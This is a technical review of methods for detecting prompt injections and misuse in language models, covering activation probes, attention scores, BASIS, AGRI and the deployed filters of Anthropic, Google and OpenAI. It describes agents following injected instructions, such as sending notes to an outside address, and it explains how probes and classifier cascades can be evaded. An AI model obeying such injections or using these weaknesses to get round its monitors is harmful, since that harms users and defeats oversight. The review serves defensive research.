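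Part of the reason may be that attention doesn't always shift in the expected direction. In one of the models, about 42% of heads gave the user's task a larger share of attention during AgentDojo attacks, and Attention Tracker discards such heads. Kawasaki and Lee built a classifier that can use shifts in either direction. It reached 0.94 on AgentDojo when trained there, but only 0.62 to 0.65 when trained on other data. Their AgentDojo sample had 51 cases, so these figures are rough. They also labelled cases by whether an attack was present, so their results don't show whether Attention Tracker would still favour successful attacks in long agent sessions. HiddenLayer, a security company, sponsored the work.

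Length alone can also distort an attention score. Zou and colleagues found that Attention Tracker raised no false alarms on four sets of short documents but flagged 98% and 99% of the clean texts in two sets of long documents. A long document presumably draws attention away from the task just because it contains more text. Gupta and Tembey gave their attacks and controls the same layout, but acknowledge that differences in length, wording, source or type of attack may have affected the scores.

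They also changed several methods to fit them into one test. PIShield was designed to detect any instruction, but here it received the whole prompt, which always contains at least one legitimate instruction. J-Lens was built to show what a model is representing, not to classify prompts. The exposure probe was trained on long sessions with tools but had to work on single prompts. The table therefore compares these adaptations, not the original methods. Both authors work for Operant AI, a security company, but they have released their data, so others can check the analysis.

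### Exposure is easier to detect than success

Dong and colleagues aimed to measure exposure to an injection independently of what the model did next. They ran agents through AgentDojo with different task environments, system prompts and attack templates, and labelled each turn by whether the latest tool result contained an injection. The label stays negative if an attacker has poisoned an email but the agent never opens it.

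The researchers trained a probe for each of eight open models on eight combinations of environment, system prompt and attack, and tested it on 16 combinations in which all three were new. The AUROCs ranged from 0.934 to 0.979, on models from 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose each model's best layer by its score on the same test. But the Qwen3-8B probe also reached 0.965 on two other benchmarks without retraining, which is good evidence that it had learned more than the quirks of AgentDojo.

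A probe's high score for exposure is a poor guide to how safe the model is. Qwen3-8B followed 24.1% of the injections that reached it and GPT-oss-20B followed 15.8%, yet their probes scored 0.976 and 0.977. GLM-5.2 and Gemma-4-31B followed only 0.4% and 2.8%, and their probes scored slightly lower, at about 0.95. Probes also worked on early versions of two Qwen models that had not yet been trained to behave as assistants.

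When Dong and colleagues fed sessions recorded from other models through Qwen3-8B, its probe detected exposure about as well as each model's own probe. This could help an operator who uses a closed model, whose activations only its developer can read. The result also shows that the signal depends mainly on the text. When Qwen3-8B reads another agent's session, it has no access to whether that agent is about to obey.

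To see whether success was as easy to detect, the researchers trained probes on Qwen3-8B with three kinds of label and tested each probe on four held-out sets, using the kind of label it was trained on.

| What the label records | AUROC on held-out data |
|---|---|
| The latest tool result contains an injection | 0.959–0.976 |
| An injection has appeared at any earlier point | 0.874–0.932 |
| The attack eventually succeeds | 0.825–0.891 |

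Success was clearly harder to detect, but still substantially detectable. Some of the gap arises because the success label describes how the whole run ended, while the probe measures the model's internal state at one moment, and the agent may still change course several turns later. A label for the agent's next action would give a fairer comparison. The success probe's negatives also combine attacks that failed with attacks that never reached the agent, so its AUROC doesn't show how well it would separate successful attacks from resisted ones.

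### Noticing an attack and following it anyway

A signal that a model has recognised an attack would be reassuring if recognition reliably led to refusal. Dong and colleagues checked whether it did on 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just read an injection and the exposure probe had correctly flagged it. The turns came from two of the hardest test settings, in banking and travel. Another language model, GPT-5.4, read Qwen3-8B's written reasoning and the action it took on each turn.

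In 196 turns (30.9%), the agent's written reasoning never mentioned the risk. In 298 (47.0%), the agent recognised the risk in its reasoning but did not defend against it effectively, and in some of these it went ahead with the attacker's task. The agent rejected the injection in its reasoning and acted safely in only 140 turns (22.1%). About two-thirds of the turns in which the reasoning mentioned the risk had no effective defence.

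These shares don't measure how often attacks succeeded, because a turn counted as defended only if the reasoning explicitly rejected the injection. An agent that ignored the injected text and carried on with its work would fall into the first group. When a turn counted as defended, the attack had failed by the end of the run 92.9% of the time, but such turns accounted for under half of the failed attacks.

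In one run, the model carried out an attacker's task even though its reasoning began with a warning about untrusted tool content. The researchers had added the warning as part of AGRI, a defence that the probe triggers. The user had asked for a French restaurant in Paris that was open on Sunday. The model restated this request and chose a restaurant, but then returned to the attacker's task, calling the email tool and sending its notes to an outside address.

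The audit weakens the idea that recognition protects a model, but doesn't refute it. Recognition may still improve the model's odds, and the study didn't compare otherwise similar turns with and without it. The term "recognition" also needs care, because the probe had flagged all 634 turns, including the 196 in which the model wrote nothing about a risk. A linear probe can find information in a model's activations that the later layers barely use, so a flag doesn't show that the model is acting on that information.

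Dong and colleagues also tried to identify what their probes respond to. They asked each model, at the start of its reasoning, to choose between opposite versions of 128 statements, and measured how closely its choices followed the probe's scores. "Prompt-injection risk is present" was not the closest match for any model. For Qwen3-8B, the closest match was a statement that a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. For the three models with the lowest attack success rates, it was a statement about injected instructions affecting what the model planned to do. This suggests a warning signal may be more useful when it connects to the model's plans, but three models are too few to establish a pattern.

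### Shortcuts in the training data

A probe can also score well without responding to attacks. Developers often combine several datasets to train a detector, then hold back a random part of the mixture for testing. If one dataset contains only harmless office emails, a probe can classify them correctly by recognising their format.

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested probes on four models using 18 public datasets of attacks and harmless prompts. Six datasets contained only malicious examples and five only benign ones. On randomly held-out examples, all the probes had an AUROC above 0.99. When Fomin left a whole dataset out of training and tested on it, the AUROC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 points, to between 0.829 and 0.920. Results on a single dataset could vary widely between models. With InjecAgent left out, a probe on Llama-3.1-8B caught 98.9% of its attacks and a probe on Qwen-3.5-2B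 caught none.

The activations make such shortcuts easy to learn. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from them with 96.6% accuracy. Fomin, who works for the security company Zenity, also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits activations into more interpretable features, on two of the models. Of the 50 features that mattered most to the probe, 28% on one model and 44% on the other lost at least half their weight, or changed direction, when a single dataset was left out of training. But removing the 14 features identified as shortcuts on Llama barely changed the AUROC, because other features made up for them, so Fomin doesn't claim that those features cause the whole drop. Seven standard methods for making a classifier generalise better failed to close the gap.

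Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough*, found a shortcut within a single dataset. They trained a probe to detect malicious banners on the screenshots a web agent reads, and it reached an AUC of 0.998 against clean screenshots. They then put other banners in the same place, with the same colours and lettering where there was any text.

| Banner | AUROC against clean screenshots | AUROC of malicious banners against this one |
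|---|---|---|
| Malicious instruction | 0.998 | – |
| Gibberish | 0.998 | 0.489 |
| Harmless instruction | 0.993 | 0.718 |
| Coloured rectangle without text | 0.691 | 0.990 |

The probe mostly detected a banner with writing on it. It ranked malicious instructions above harmless ones more often than not, so it may have picked up some of the meaning, but with only 20 test sessions the uncertainty is large. For injections in ordinary text, a classifier that used four simple facts, including how much longer the prompt was than its clean version, beat the probe with a perfect score of 1.000. The test could therefore be passed without reading the injection, although this classifier would be useless in practice because a working monitor has no clean version to compare with.

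These results cast more doubt on some presence detectors than on others. Dong and colleagues trained their probe on far more data than Li and colleagues did, and its scores held up in new environments and on other benchmarks, so they probably don't depend on a quirk of one dataset. But the probe could still pass all those tests by relying on a feature common to most injections, such as text addressed to the assistant. That feature would work well as a sign of injection until the agent met a legitimate file that contained instructions for it.

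The same problem affects claims about compromise. If attacks from one source succeed more often and also share a style, a detector of that style will seem to predict success. Gupta and Tembey kept the prompt layout constant, which removes one shortcut, but their successful and resisted attacks were different texts. A stronger test would compare successes and failures of the same type, source and length, and check how well type, source and length alone predict success. An even better test would give identical text to two models, one that follows it and one that resists, so that any difference in the detector's scores could not come from the wording.

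A detector that reads only the activations before the first word of a reply can estimate how likely a failure is, but it can't tell which runs of the same prompt will fail. No choice of test data can remove this limit. Models often pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt may lead to a refusal on one run and compliance on the next, even though those activations are the same both times.

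## Combining a threat signal with a prediction of failure

If a defence refuses every email containing an injected instruction, an outsider can stop the assistant from summarising an inbox by planting a single sentence. To avoid this, Qin and colleagues designed BASIS to reject an input only if it seems likely both to contain an injection and to make the model follow it. Both estimates use attention weights computed while the model reads its prompt, so BASIS can refuse before the model writes anything and needs no second language model.

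### Two probes on the same measurements

For each attention head h in each layer l, BASIS adds up the attention that the last token of the prompt gives to the developer's instructions (S_ins) and to the untrusted data (S_data). The *attention competition ratio* is

ρ(l,h) = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. This is essentially Attention Tracker's focus score, but BASIS keeps a separate value for every head instead of averaging a selected few. Each probe then turns the full list of ratios into a probability:

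p = σ(w · ρ + b)

The weights w set how much each head counts, b is a constant, and σ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. A penalty during training sets most weights to zero.

The *existence probe* trains on clean and attacked inputs, labelled by whether the researchers had inserted an injection. The *breach probe* trains on attacked inputs alone, labelled by whether the model followed the injection. With no clean inputs in its training set, the breach probe can't do well by telling attacks from ordinary text and has to separate successful attacks from failed ones. BASIS combines the two in one rule:

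reject if p_exist > τ_p and p_breach > τ_b

The thresholds τ_p and τ_b can be set independently. An input with a high existence score and a low breach score is treated as a resisted attack and allowed through. Some commercial misuse filters also run checks in sequence, though mainly to save computation.

The two probes use different parts of the model. On Qwen3-8B, the existence probe used about 10 heads per task and the breach probe used 100 to 300. In a summarisation test on Mistral-Nemo, the existence probe's heads were mostly in early layers and the breach probe's were mostly in middle and late layers.

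*Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similar separation by changing activations directly. In Qwen3-4B, a simple classifier could tell attacks from harmless questions at every layer with at least 80% accuracy. But swapping average activations from resisted attacks into runs where the model obeyed an attack had little effect in the first half of the network. At layer 24 of 36, the swap turned about 90% of those runs into refusals. The peak effect fell to about 12% on two public benchmarks with more varied wording. It was also weaker in reasoning models and agents, so the finding may not carry over to the systems where injections do most harm.

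### How many refusals were needed

Qin and colleagues tested BASIS on six models and four tasks: classifying sentiment, translating, summarising and answering questions about a passage. Each attack contained an instruction to output only a set phrase, such as "banana smoothie recipe", so a program could label breaches by checking the output.

They wrote six prompt templates for each task, and each template after the first adds one protection to the previous one. L0 puts the task and the data in a single message, and L1 moves the task to the system message. L2 marks where the data begins and ends, and L3 adds a cue for the answer. L4 repeats the task after the data, and L5 tells the model to ignore any instructions in the data.

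Two measures describe the final decisions:

FPR-S = resisted attacks rejected / all resisted attacks

residual attack success = breaches let through / all attacks

The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B on sentiment classification, with 500 test attacks per template. The last column is calculated from the others.

| Template | Resisted | Breaches | FPR-S | Residual attack success | Share of breaches let through |
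|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 322 | 178 | 12.4% | 1.6% | 4.5% |
| L1 | 235 | 265 | 8.9% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| L2 | 457 | 43 | 9.2% | 1.8% | 20.9% |
| L3 | 450 | 50 | 6.2% | 1.2% | 12.0% |
| L4 | 500 | 0 | 0.2% | 0% | – |
| L5 | 500 | 0 | 0% | 0% | – |

With the plainest template, L0, rejecting every attack means 500 rejections, of which only 178 (36%) prevent a breach. BASIS rejects about 210 of the 500, and about 170 of those rejections prevent a breach. It lets through 8 breaches and about 282 attacks that the model resists, which is roughly 35 completed tasks for each extra breach. That is a good trade when a breach only means printing a silly phrase, but it would be a poor one for an assistant that might forward the company's invoices.

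Residual attack success can make the breach probe look better than it is. It was lower at L2 than at L1 because the model itself resisted far more attacks at L2, even though BASIS missed about a fifth of the breaches at L2 and only 7% at L1.

At L4 and L5, the model resisted all 500 attacks, so a service with no detector would have done as well as one with BASIS or with a presence detector that blocked every attack. On this task, a better prompt helped more than the probe. Developers still need to test their prompts, because moving the task to the system message at L1 increased breaches from 178 to 265.

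Qin and colleagues suggest ranking templates by the breach probe's average score before deployment. Across 144 combinations of model, task and template, a score of this kind had a rank correlation of −0.99 with actual attack success. However, training the probe requires running attacks and recording which ones work, so a developer could compare the templates' success rates directly.

### What the breach probe learned

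Averaged over the models and tasks, the existence score predicted which attacks would cause breaches with an AUROC of 0.707, compared with 0.953 for the breach probe. A single probe trained on all the inputs, with clean inputs and resisted attacks both labelled "no breach", reached 0.949, had nearly the same FPR-S and rejected no clean inputs. Almost all the improvement over the existence score therefore comes from the outcome labels, not from using two probes. The existence probe is still useful because it lets the operator log attacks that BASIS allows to pass.

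Sentiment classification was the easiest of the four tasks for BASIS. FPR-S averaged 9.3% across the six models for sentiment but 30.7% for translation. When Qwen3-32B translated text with template L2, BASIS rejected 22% of the resisted attacks and still let through 94 of 359 breaches.

Some of the breach probe's AUROC may come from recognising the template. Qin and colleagues trained the probe on all six templates together and appear to have pooled them when computing the AUROC. Based on the counts in the table, a score that used only the template's identity would reach about 0.85 on Qwen3-8B's sentiment task, compared with the probe's 0.986. The probe also did well within single templates, so recognising the template explains only part of its success. But it could have learned which of the six attack types usually work, and the researchers tested only the existence probe on unseen types.

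*MechAudit-40* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt that breach prediction transfers. Guo, Shi and colleagues ran 40 kinds of attack on five models and read the models' activations at the end of the prompt. Their detector detected attacks of a kind left out of its training with an AUROC of 0.993. Their predictions of whether an attack would succeed were close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.512, when scored separately for each combination of attack and model. Catching 95% of the successful attacks would have meant flagging about 90% of the failed ones. Pooling all the records raised the AUROC to 0.656, because the predictor had learned which combinations usually succeed.

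The two studies are compatible. Qin and colleagues trained a new breach probe for each model and task and tested it on familiar types of attack that all had the same kind of goal. Guo and colleagues included attacks as different as poisoned databases and tampered model weights, with a separate definition of success for each. Breach prediction therefore seems to work when the model, task and attacks are all familiar, but nobody has yet shown that it works on new kinds of attack.

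Even in familiar conditions, the labels are uncertain because BASIS labels each attack from a single run of the model. When Wen and colleagues sampled a model's replies repeatedly, they found prompts that it sometimes resisted and sometimes obeyed. On average, the model resisted these prompts 57% of the time. Some attacks that the training data recorded as resisted will therefore succeed against a service that samples its replies.

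### Known-answer detection as a test of susceptibility

Another method, *known-answer detection*, looks directly for a failure by testing whether a text can hijack a particular language model. As *DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the method instructs the model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model doesn't repeat the key, it has probably obeyed something in the text.

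Qin and colleagues ran this test on the same six models. It detected injections with an AUROC of about 0.98 on Gemma2-2B and Mistral-Nemo, but only 0.611 on Llama-3.1-8B and 0.500 on all three Qwen3 models. Their explanation is that a model that resists injections returns the key whether or not the text contains an injection, so the test cannot distinguish the two cases. The test therefore measures how susceptible the model is, and it detects the presence of injections no better than chance when the model resists them.

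That reasoning is sound, but it may not explain the Qwen3 results. Qwen3-32B followed 458 of the 500 sentiment attacks at L0, so it was not generally resistant. It may have resisted better during the known-answer test, as it did at L5, where it followed only one attack. But an AUROC of 0.500 on every task for all three models suggests that almost every input received the same score, and the test also flagged every clean input. A fault in reading the score could produce the same pattern.

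Liu and colleagues made the test more useful by running it on a separate model that they trained to be easy to hijack. During training, they alternated between improving attacks designed to evade the detector and updating the detector to catch them. The resulting detector, DataSentinel, had a false-positive rate close to zero and missed at most 7% of the existing attacks they tried. DataSentinel works by observing a failure, but it is a presence detector because its model is meant to be hijacked even by injections that the application's own model would resist. An alarm therefore shows that the text can hijack DataSentinel's model, but not whether it would hijack the application's.

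### A reminder instead of a refusal

BASIS makes refusals rarer by predicting failures. Another option is to replace the refusal with a milder response, which does little harm if the agent was already resisting the attack. Dong and colleagues did this in AGRI (Action-Guiding Reasoning Intervention), which uses their probe for exposure to injections. When the probe's score passes 0.5, AGRI inserts a few sentences at the start of the agent's reasoning to warn it that the tool content may contain an injected task and direct it back to the user's request. The reminder stays active for the next three turns while the agent keeps working.

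The evaluation of AGRI covered six models in eight of the hardest AgentDojo settings, with 3,408 attack trials per model. Utility was the share of ordinary tasks completed when there was no attack, measured over 291 runs. A comparison version inserted the reminder at every turn, to show what the probe added.

| Model | Attack success: no defence | Every turn | With probe | Utility: no defence | Every turn | With probe |
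|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 3.6% | 2.9% | 65.6% | 54.3% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 7.7% | 2.3% | 3.2% | 50.7% | 29.2% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 43.2% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 93.8% | 82.6% | 88.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 34.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 92.4% | 82.4% | 89.7% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 44.0% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 70.6% | 56.0% | 66.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 91.4% | 91.1% | 91.8% |

The reminder provided most of the protection against attacks, and the probe limited the loss of utility. Averaged over the six models, attack success fell from 31% to about 3% whether the reminder appeared at every turn or only when the probe triggered it. Utility fell from 77% to 66% with the reminder at every turn, but only to 76% with the probe.

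The probe isn't necessary for every model. Dong and colleagues also tried adding a short safety reminder to every tool result. On Qwen3.5-27B, this cut attack success to 0.1% and kept utility at 89.0%, almost the same as AGRI. On Qwen3-8B, attack success was still 18.2%, far above AGRI's 2.9%.

The utility figures come from tasks without attacks, so they don't show how often an agent finishes the user's work after reading an injection. A low FPR-S is supposed to make that happen more often. The agent may also fail to follow the reminder. In one failed run, the agent reasoned that it must not act on an injected request to change the recipient of a recurring payment, but its next tool call did not follow that reasoning.

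A simple inequality shows why a cheap response makes a presence signal worth acting on. Responding to an alarm pays if

P(breach given alarm) × r × B > C

where r is the share of breaches that the response prevents, B is the cost of a breach and C is the cost of the response. In the invented service with a million requests a day, about 1% of presence alarms were breaches. A refusal that prevents every breach would therefore pay only if a breach cost more than 100 times as much as a refusal. Suppose that a reminder prevents 90% of breaches and costs a tenth as much as a refusal. It would pay once a breach cost about 11 times as much as a refusal. Refusing would become the better choice only when a breach cost more than about 900 times as much, which is plausible for a large bank transfer but not for a spoiled summary.

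### Whether to let resisted attacks pass

The case for letting resisted attacks pass is strongest when the model resists most attacks, a breach does limited damage and the user still needs the work done. An operator who lets an input pass can still log the attack, block the sender or withhold risky tools for the rest of the session. Guo and colleagues recommend responding to a presence alarm with containment, logging or a second check instead of automatic termination.

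One objection is that the operator knowingly lets attackers through, and they can try again. At L0, an attack had a 1.6% chance of both working and getting past BASIS. If attempts were independent, 100 of them would give an attacker about an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. A defence that blocks every detected injection avoids this risk as long as its detector keeps catching them.

An attack that fails now may also succeed later. BASIS was tested on single replies, where the danger is over once the model has answered. But an agent keeps the injected text in its context and may follow it several steps later, after the task or the available tools change. So a prediction made at one step can't justify trusting the agent for the rest of the session, and the operator would need to repeat it before each important action.

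Outcome labels also go out of date when the model changes, and the jump in breaches between L0 and L1 shows that editing the prompt can be enough to cause this. Retraining took little work for BASIS. On Qwen3-8B's sentiment task, 100 training examples gave the breach probe an AUROC above 0.95, and a program could label them by matching text. Retraining would take much more work for an agent whose failures need careful judgement to label. Presence detectors that read a model's internals have a similar problem. When Guo and colleagues moved their detector to a new model without recalibrating it and tested it on unseen categories of attack, its recall fell to 5%.

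Attackers may also adapt to the second probe. Since BASIS rejects an input only when both scores are high, an attacker has to lower just one of them. Qin and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-8B, with sentiment classification and template L3, by letting attackers see the probes' scores. In the worst of four conditions, 45 of 50 attacks worked on the model and BASIS caught 33 of those 45, so 24% of the attacks succeeded despite the defence. BASIS caught every breach in the other three conditions. The breach probe can therefore be evaded, but a test with only 50 attacks per condition, on one model and one task, can't establish how often a determined attacker would manage it. Dong and colleagues did not test attacks optimised directly against their probe or AGRI.

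Adding a breach probe doesn't help detect unprovoked harm, because BASIS passes any input in which the existence probe detects no injection. Training the single probe on the same data wouldn't help either, because its labels mark every clean input as safe.

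## How deployed misuse filters have been scored

BASIS keeps its two probabilities separate, so an operator can tell which event each refers to. The filters that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI built against misuse of their models are harder to interpret. They are meant to detect users who want help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons, so the threat is usually the user's request. The model's training fails if the model writes a harmful answer, and the service as a whole fails if that answer reaches the user. Some published scores concern the request, some concern the answer, and others only count alarms, whatever caused them.

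### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are named after a "constitution", a set of rules about permitted and restricted content that language models use to generate training examples. The 2025 version had an input classifier, which read the user's prompt, and an output classifier, which read the model's reply without the prompt. An alarm from the input classifier meant that a restricted request had arrived. If the output classifier raised an alarm, the model had begun to write restricted content, so its training to refuse had failed.

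*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 2025 system refused 0.38% of production traffic and added 23% to computing costs. The refusal rate combines both classifiers, so it doesn't show how many refusals came from each, or how often the model had already started to comply.

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic also looked for a way to screen prompts with less compute. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, they trained probes on about 70,000 synthetic prompts with presence labels. Half of these prompts tried to obtain information about making biological weapons. The harmful prompts in the test set were more mixed. About 4,000 were dangerous questions reworded in various ways. Another 2,500 came from red-teaming, in which people attack a system to test its defences, and the researchers chose these because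 each had drawn a harmful reply.

Part of the test therefore measured how well a presence detector catches requests that lead to failure. But the red-teamers had attacked Claude 3.5 models, while the probes used the activations of Claude 3 Sonnet, which might have refused some of the same prompts. The test set also relied on the output classifier to identify harmful replies, so it left out any failures the classifier missed.

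### One classifier for the whole exchange

Some replies look harmful only when read alongside the request, so Cunningham, Wei and colleagues replaced the separate prompt and reply classifiers with a single exchange classifier. It judges the prompt, then judges the reply in context, one batch of tokens at a time, as the model writes it. It can stop the reply at any point.

An alarm from this classifier can mean that a threat is present or that a safeguard has failed. If it fires on the prompt, the model never gets to answer, so nobody learns whether it would have refused. If it fires halfway through an answer, the model has probably begun to comply. The training doesn't separate the two cases either. For the first exchange classifier, the team reused its input classifier, which worked well enough without special training. Later probes were trained on one label per exchange, which recorded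 whether it contained harmful content that called for a refusal. The Iris Cyber Probe, by contrast, had separate labels for harmful requests and harmful assistance.

The way the team trained its probes does affect when they fire. A probe produces a score at every token, but the label describes the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless chemistry question and only one of them turns dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probability of harm during the shared opening towards 50%, because half of the exchanges that begin this way end badly. To avoid this, the team multiplied the training error at each token t by a weight:

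w(t) = exp(z(t)/τ) / Σ exp(z(s)/τ)

Here z(t) is the probe's score averaged over the last 16 tokens, τ is a constant that the team set to 1, and the sum runs over all scored tokens s in the exchange. Tokens with low scores get little weight, so low scores on the opening of an exchange that later becomes harmful bring little penalty. In a harmless exchange, a confident false alarm gets a large weight and a heavy penalty. The probe thus learns to raise its score when harmful content appears, not when the opening suggests that it will.

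Running a large classifier on every exchange is expensive, so the team tried a cascade. A small classifier read everything and passed about 10% of traffic to a larger one. In the final system, built for Claude Sonnet 4.5, a probe does the first reading and passes on about 5.5%. A separate classifier then scores those exchanges, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

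The team ran this system for a month from 1 December 2025 in shadow deployment, scoring live traffic without acting on the results. It flagged 0.05% of traffic. A million exchanges would produce about 55,000 escalations from the probe and 500 flags, so fewer than one in a hundred escalations led to a flag.

A first-stage alarm adds only a little computation, so its threshold can be low. But an exchange that the first stage wrongly clears never reaches the second, so the cascade can't catch more harmful exchanges than its first stage does. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned that attackers might exploit this by concentrating on the weaker model.

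### What a flag rate counts

The share of traffic that a filter flags depends on three quantities:

flag rate = P(harmful) × recall + P(harmless) × false-positive rate

A single number can't determine all three. The 500 flags in a million exchanges could be attacks that Claude would have refused, attacks that it would have answered, or students' chemistry homework. A filter that had stopped working would have a flag rate of zero, which is the best possible score.

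The figure does limit the number of false positives, since the system flagged at most 500 harmless exchanges in that million. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues sometimes treat the flag rate as the false-positive rate. The two are close if almost all traffic is harmless, but at rates this low even a few real attacks can make them differ. If one exchange in 5,000 were harmful and the filter caught them all, 200 of the 500 flags would be correct.

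The team doesn't report how many of the flagged exchanges Claude would have refused anyway. Blocking those exchanges adds little protection, and the user loses little. A shadow deployment is well suited to measuring this, since the model answers as usual while the filter scores the exchange. Judging the replies to the flagged prompts would show how often the filter catches a failure of the model's training.

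The drop from 0.38% to 0.05% also overstates how much the design itself improved. The 2025 pair refused only 0.073% of production traffic when the team rebuilt it for comparison.

| System | Production traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per thousand queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt 2025 pair | 0.073% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Single exchange classifier | 0.038% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
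| First cascade | 0.036% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Final system with probe | 0.050% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

On these figures, the final system flagged about a third less traffic than the older design but more than either of the systems in between. The systems guarded different Claude models, so differences in what users asked may explain some of the variation.

Two filters that flag the same share of all traffic can also differ in how often they wrongly flag a particular group, such as biologists. The team set its probe and its separate classifiers to the same refusal rate, 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations. At that setting, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the classifiers did.

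### What the red-teaming counts

The vulnerability figures come much closer to measuring failure. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, for bounties of up to $35,000. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. The scoring didn't distinguish between attacks stopped by the model and attacks stopped by the filter, so it tested the whole system.

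The rate measures how much effort it takes to find a reusable weakness, not the chance that a harmful request succeeds. Only a method that worked on most of the questions counted, so a single harmful answer was not enough. Once an attacker has found such a method, it may keep working until the company notices and closes the gap. The damage depends on how often people use the method after it is found.

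The counts are also very small. At the old design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. This calculation assumes that queries are independent, but a single attack takes many queries. The team also replaced four of the eight questions during testing and gave participants sample questions with marking guides. These changes may have made the later systems easier to attack.

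In roughly 1,700 hours of attempts, nobody found a method that got the final system to answer all eight questions at half the detail of an unprotected model. The bounty programme had found no method that fully defeated the first cascade either, but experts outside the programme later found one, with substantial effort and automated tools.

The team also tested classifiers on about 7,000 recorded attacks. An attack counted as successful only if a grader judged the reply harmful and the classifier never fired, so the success rate directly measures how often harmful replies got through. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the best probe. The real rate may be higher, because an alarm at the end of a reply still counted as a successful defence, even though a user watching the text appear could have read most of the answer by then.

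### Google's probes for Gemini

Google's filter has a simpler target. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks from the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes read only what the user sends. Security experts labelled the main sets of attacks and of harmless security questions, so an alarm means a harmful request is present, regardless of how Gemini would have responded.

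The work informed filters that Google has since deployed, but the error rates below come from test sets. The table compares the team's chosen probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a monitor that reads the text and gives a verdict.

| Test set | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless requests flagged** | | |
| Short coding requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Very long coding requests | 1.2% | 0.7% |
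| Short security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Security conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Attacks missed** | | |
| Short requests | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Very long requests | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Conversations that gradually turn harmful | 26.3% | 13.5% |
| Known jailbreaks | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| New disguised requests | 42.5% | 20.7% |

The team ranked the detectors by a single weighted error that combined false alarms and missed attacks. It was 2.64% for the probe and 2.04% for Flash. The weights penalise a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because ordinary traffic is much more common. This is a sensible way to choose a threshold, but the 2.64% doesn't show that the probe missed more than two-fifths of one set of attacks.

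Because attacks are rare, even a 0.7% false-positive rate can make most of the probe's alarms false. In a service with a million ordinary coding requests and 1,000 short attacks, only about 12% of the alarms would be correct.

The disguised requests come closest to testing the probe on safeguard failures. The team had Gemini 2.5 Pro hide each attack in a story. To discard prompts that the disguise had made harmless, they kept a prompt only if an automated grader found the model's reply harmful. This check confirms that the request was still dangerous, but not that the deployed Gemini, with all its safeguards, would have answered it. The disguise is also a likely reason for the high miss rate, so the result doesn't show that the probe is generally worse at catching attacks that succeed.

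Google's cascade differs slightly from Anthropic's. It accepts a request if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and sends only the uncertain cases in between to a language model. When about 8% of requests went to Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The team also reports that a cascade can beat Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. The margins of error overlap, so the cost saving is better established than the gain in accuracy.

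The second stage still judges the request, so adding it improves threat detection but does not measure safeguard failures. A language model's verdict on a request, when it acts as a monitor, also does not predict how the model itself will respond to that request. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, which describes a benchmark of commercial filters, warns that a model that flags a question as harmful will often still answer it.

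Kramár and colleagues call probes on the model's outputs an important direction for future work. They did not test whether a probe could be used to stop a reply partway through, which would require outcome labels as well as probing the outputs.

### OpenAI's three kinds of check

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna, describes several checks with different targets. The first is a fast topic classifier that decides whether a message concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. Both a nursing student and someone planning a poisoning could set it off. Its alarm means only that the conversation needs a closer look, not that a threat is present or that a safeguard has failed.

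Flagged material goes to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to classify the reply by OpenAI's threat categories and block it if the risk is high. Because it assesses the answering model's reply, it comes closer to detecting a failed safeguard. But OpenAI also uses it to withhold some help that the answering model's training allows, such as certain kinds of laboratory troubleshooting. A block can therefore mean that the answering model's training failed, or that the model behaved as trained and the filter applied a stricter rule.

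With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added activation classifiers for Sol and Terra. These classifiers monitor the model's internal activations during a reply for signs that it is about to write something harmful. If one fires, the system pauses the text on the user's screen, uses a second check to determine whether the content is harmful, and then blocks the reply or lets it continue. The classifiers are designed to detect a failure before it is complete, and a false alarm may delay the user only briefly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement for a later, more capable model.

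For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports recall for the topic classifier and the reasoner working together.

| | Biology | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts | 87.7% | 74.9% |
| Harmful replies | 89.7% | 79.8% |
| Overall | 94.8% | 80.6% |

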